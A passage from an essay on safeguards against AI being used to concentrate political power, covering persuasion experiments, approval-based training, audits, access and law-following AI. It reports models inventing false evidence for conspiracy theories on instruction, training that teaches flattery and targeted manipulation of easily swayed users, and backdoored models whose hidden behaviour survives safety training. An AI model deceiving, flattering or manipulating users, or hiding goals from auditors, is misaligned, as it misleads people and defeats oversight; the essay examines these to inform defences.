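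Costello and colleagues also tested a much simpler safeguard, instructing GPT-4o to persuade only with accurate and truthful arguments. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect, and still lowered belief roughly as well as before. In about 15% of conversations it didn't promote the theory at all, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

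The remaining 4.6 points came largely from true statements arranged to suggest something false, which are hard for a fact-checker to catch. The bigger weakness is that whoever controls the system prompt can delete the instruction, so it protects people from a careless company but not from one that wants to mislead them.

### Training for more than approval

Developers often train models partly on users' ratings. The study of Claude conversations found that users tend to approve of replies that could disempower them, so this training can teach a model to flatter. This happened by accident at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery.

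Simulations suggest that the damage could be hard to see. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. Manipulating so few users would barely change an average satisfaction score.

One alternative is to ask for the rating later. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried this with a shopping assistant, collecting ratings only after simulating what happened following the purchase. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to hide a product's missing features, while one trained on delayed ratings gave more useful advice. But political decisions rarely give feedback as quick or clear as a buyer gets when checking whether a new television has the right socket. Someone would have to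 decide what counts as a good political outcome, which could turn the developer into one of Kant's guardians.

### What Anthropic's constitution asks of Claude

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it tries to give Claude through training. Under it, Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, offer balanced perspectives and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming.

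The document also tells Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with such a seizure even if Anthropic asks. This extends Sharp's idea of refusal from clerks and soldiers to the software that might replace them.

Stating these aims publicly lets outsiders hold the company to them, but it doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Costello and colleagues' last experiment included Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released shortly after the constitution. When the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it did so in 97% of conversations, and about 41% of its supporting claims were false. The constitution allows Claude to write persuasively on request, but the people in these conversations hadn't asked for invented evidence. Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution,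 which doesn't cover all of its specialised models.

### Rival providers

The same experiment gives some support to Page's hope for competition. Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also complied in most conversations, but GPT-5.2 did so only 21% of the time and usually argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead.

Someone who consulted two of the four models at random would therefore have had a 50% chance of picking two that were willing to mislead her. With three models, the chance of missing GPT-5.2 would have fallen to 25%. In practice, competing AIs would rarely all receive the same dishonest instruction, so her odds should usually be better. She would still have to notice that the answers conflicted and work out which to believe. The corrections in the experiment worked well, but they came with an admission that the first AI had lied, which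 no company is likely to volunteer.

Competition also rewards whatever customers like, and in this case they preferred the misleading AI. Competition may protect people from an owner who pushes one party's line, because supporters of the other party will leave, but it protects them much less from flattery, because everyone likes it.

### Audits

Audits for political slant already exist. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model matched requests from opposite sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, and checks whether the model puts equal effort into both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness and Grok 4 scored 96%. Grok scored this high even though xAI had often adjusted its political answers that year. The test can miss an owner's influence, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still repeat its owner's opinions when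 someone asks a plain question.

A company that writes its own neutrality test decides what counts as neutral and can train its models to pass. Outside auditors are more credible, and they caught Grok's changes quickly. Altman recommends independent audits for this reason, but auditors would need regular access to the versions the public uses.

Hidden loyalties are harder to find, because a model might act on one only in rare circumstances, such as a constitutional crisis. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue an unwanted goal and challenged four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. An auditor who can only talk to a company's model may therefore learn very little about any hidden loyalties.

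The exercise was also easier than the real problem, because the teams knew there was something to find and nobody had designed the goal to stay hidden during an investigation. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), another Anthropic study, trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behaviour. An audit that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that a model is loyal to the public.

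### Strong models for everyone

Wide access to strong models would reduce the speed advantage that worries Hadshar. A newspaper with a strong model could examine a thousand-page budget the day it came out, and an opposition party could test whether the government's economic forecasts made sense. Altman suggests public-interest platforms, which could serve people who can't pay.

Familiarity with AI might make people harder to mislead. Across Costello and colleagues' four experiments, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. But people who are already stubborn may use AI more, so the experiments don't show that giving people chatbots would make them more resistant.

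Equal access to AI wouldn't give citizens equal power, because a ministry could run far more copies of a model than a citizen could. Developers also have a serious reason to restrict strong models, which can help criminals attack computer systems or make weapons. If developers publish a model for anyone to download, users can train its safeguards away. A sensible compromise might give journalists, courts and legislatures early access to capable models while keeping the most dangerous abilities restricted, though someone would have to choose which journalists qualify.

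### Government AI that obeys the law

The last measure is to design the AI agents that might replace soldiers and officials so that they refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes this for AI agents, especially those that work for a government. An automated tax office would then refuse to audit the president's critics without legal grounds, and an automated army would refuse to close parliament. Forethought recommends something similar to prevent coups.

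The idea has an advantage over relying on human consciences, because a legislature could require it in purchasing contracts before the machines arrived and test it with simulated orders. Developers already know how to train models to refuse some requests, but Costello and colleagues' results show how much refusals vary between companies. Passing a laboratory test would also be weak evidence of how a machine would respond to an order during a real emergency.

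Laws are also open to interpretation. If the president's own lawyers decide what the machines may do, obeying the law could amount to obeying the president. The machines would need to follow independent courts and be updated by officials outside the president's control. Even these safeguards would work only where the law restrains the government. In a country whose laws required the police to watch everyone, an AI system that always obeyed the law would carry out Page's bad scenario.
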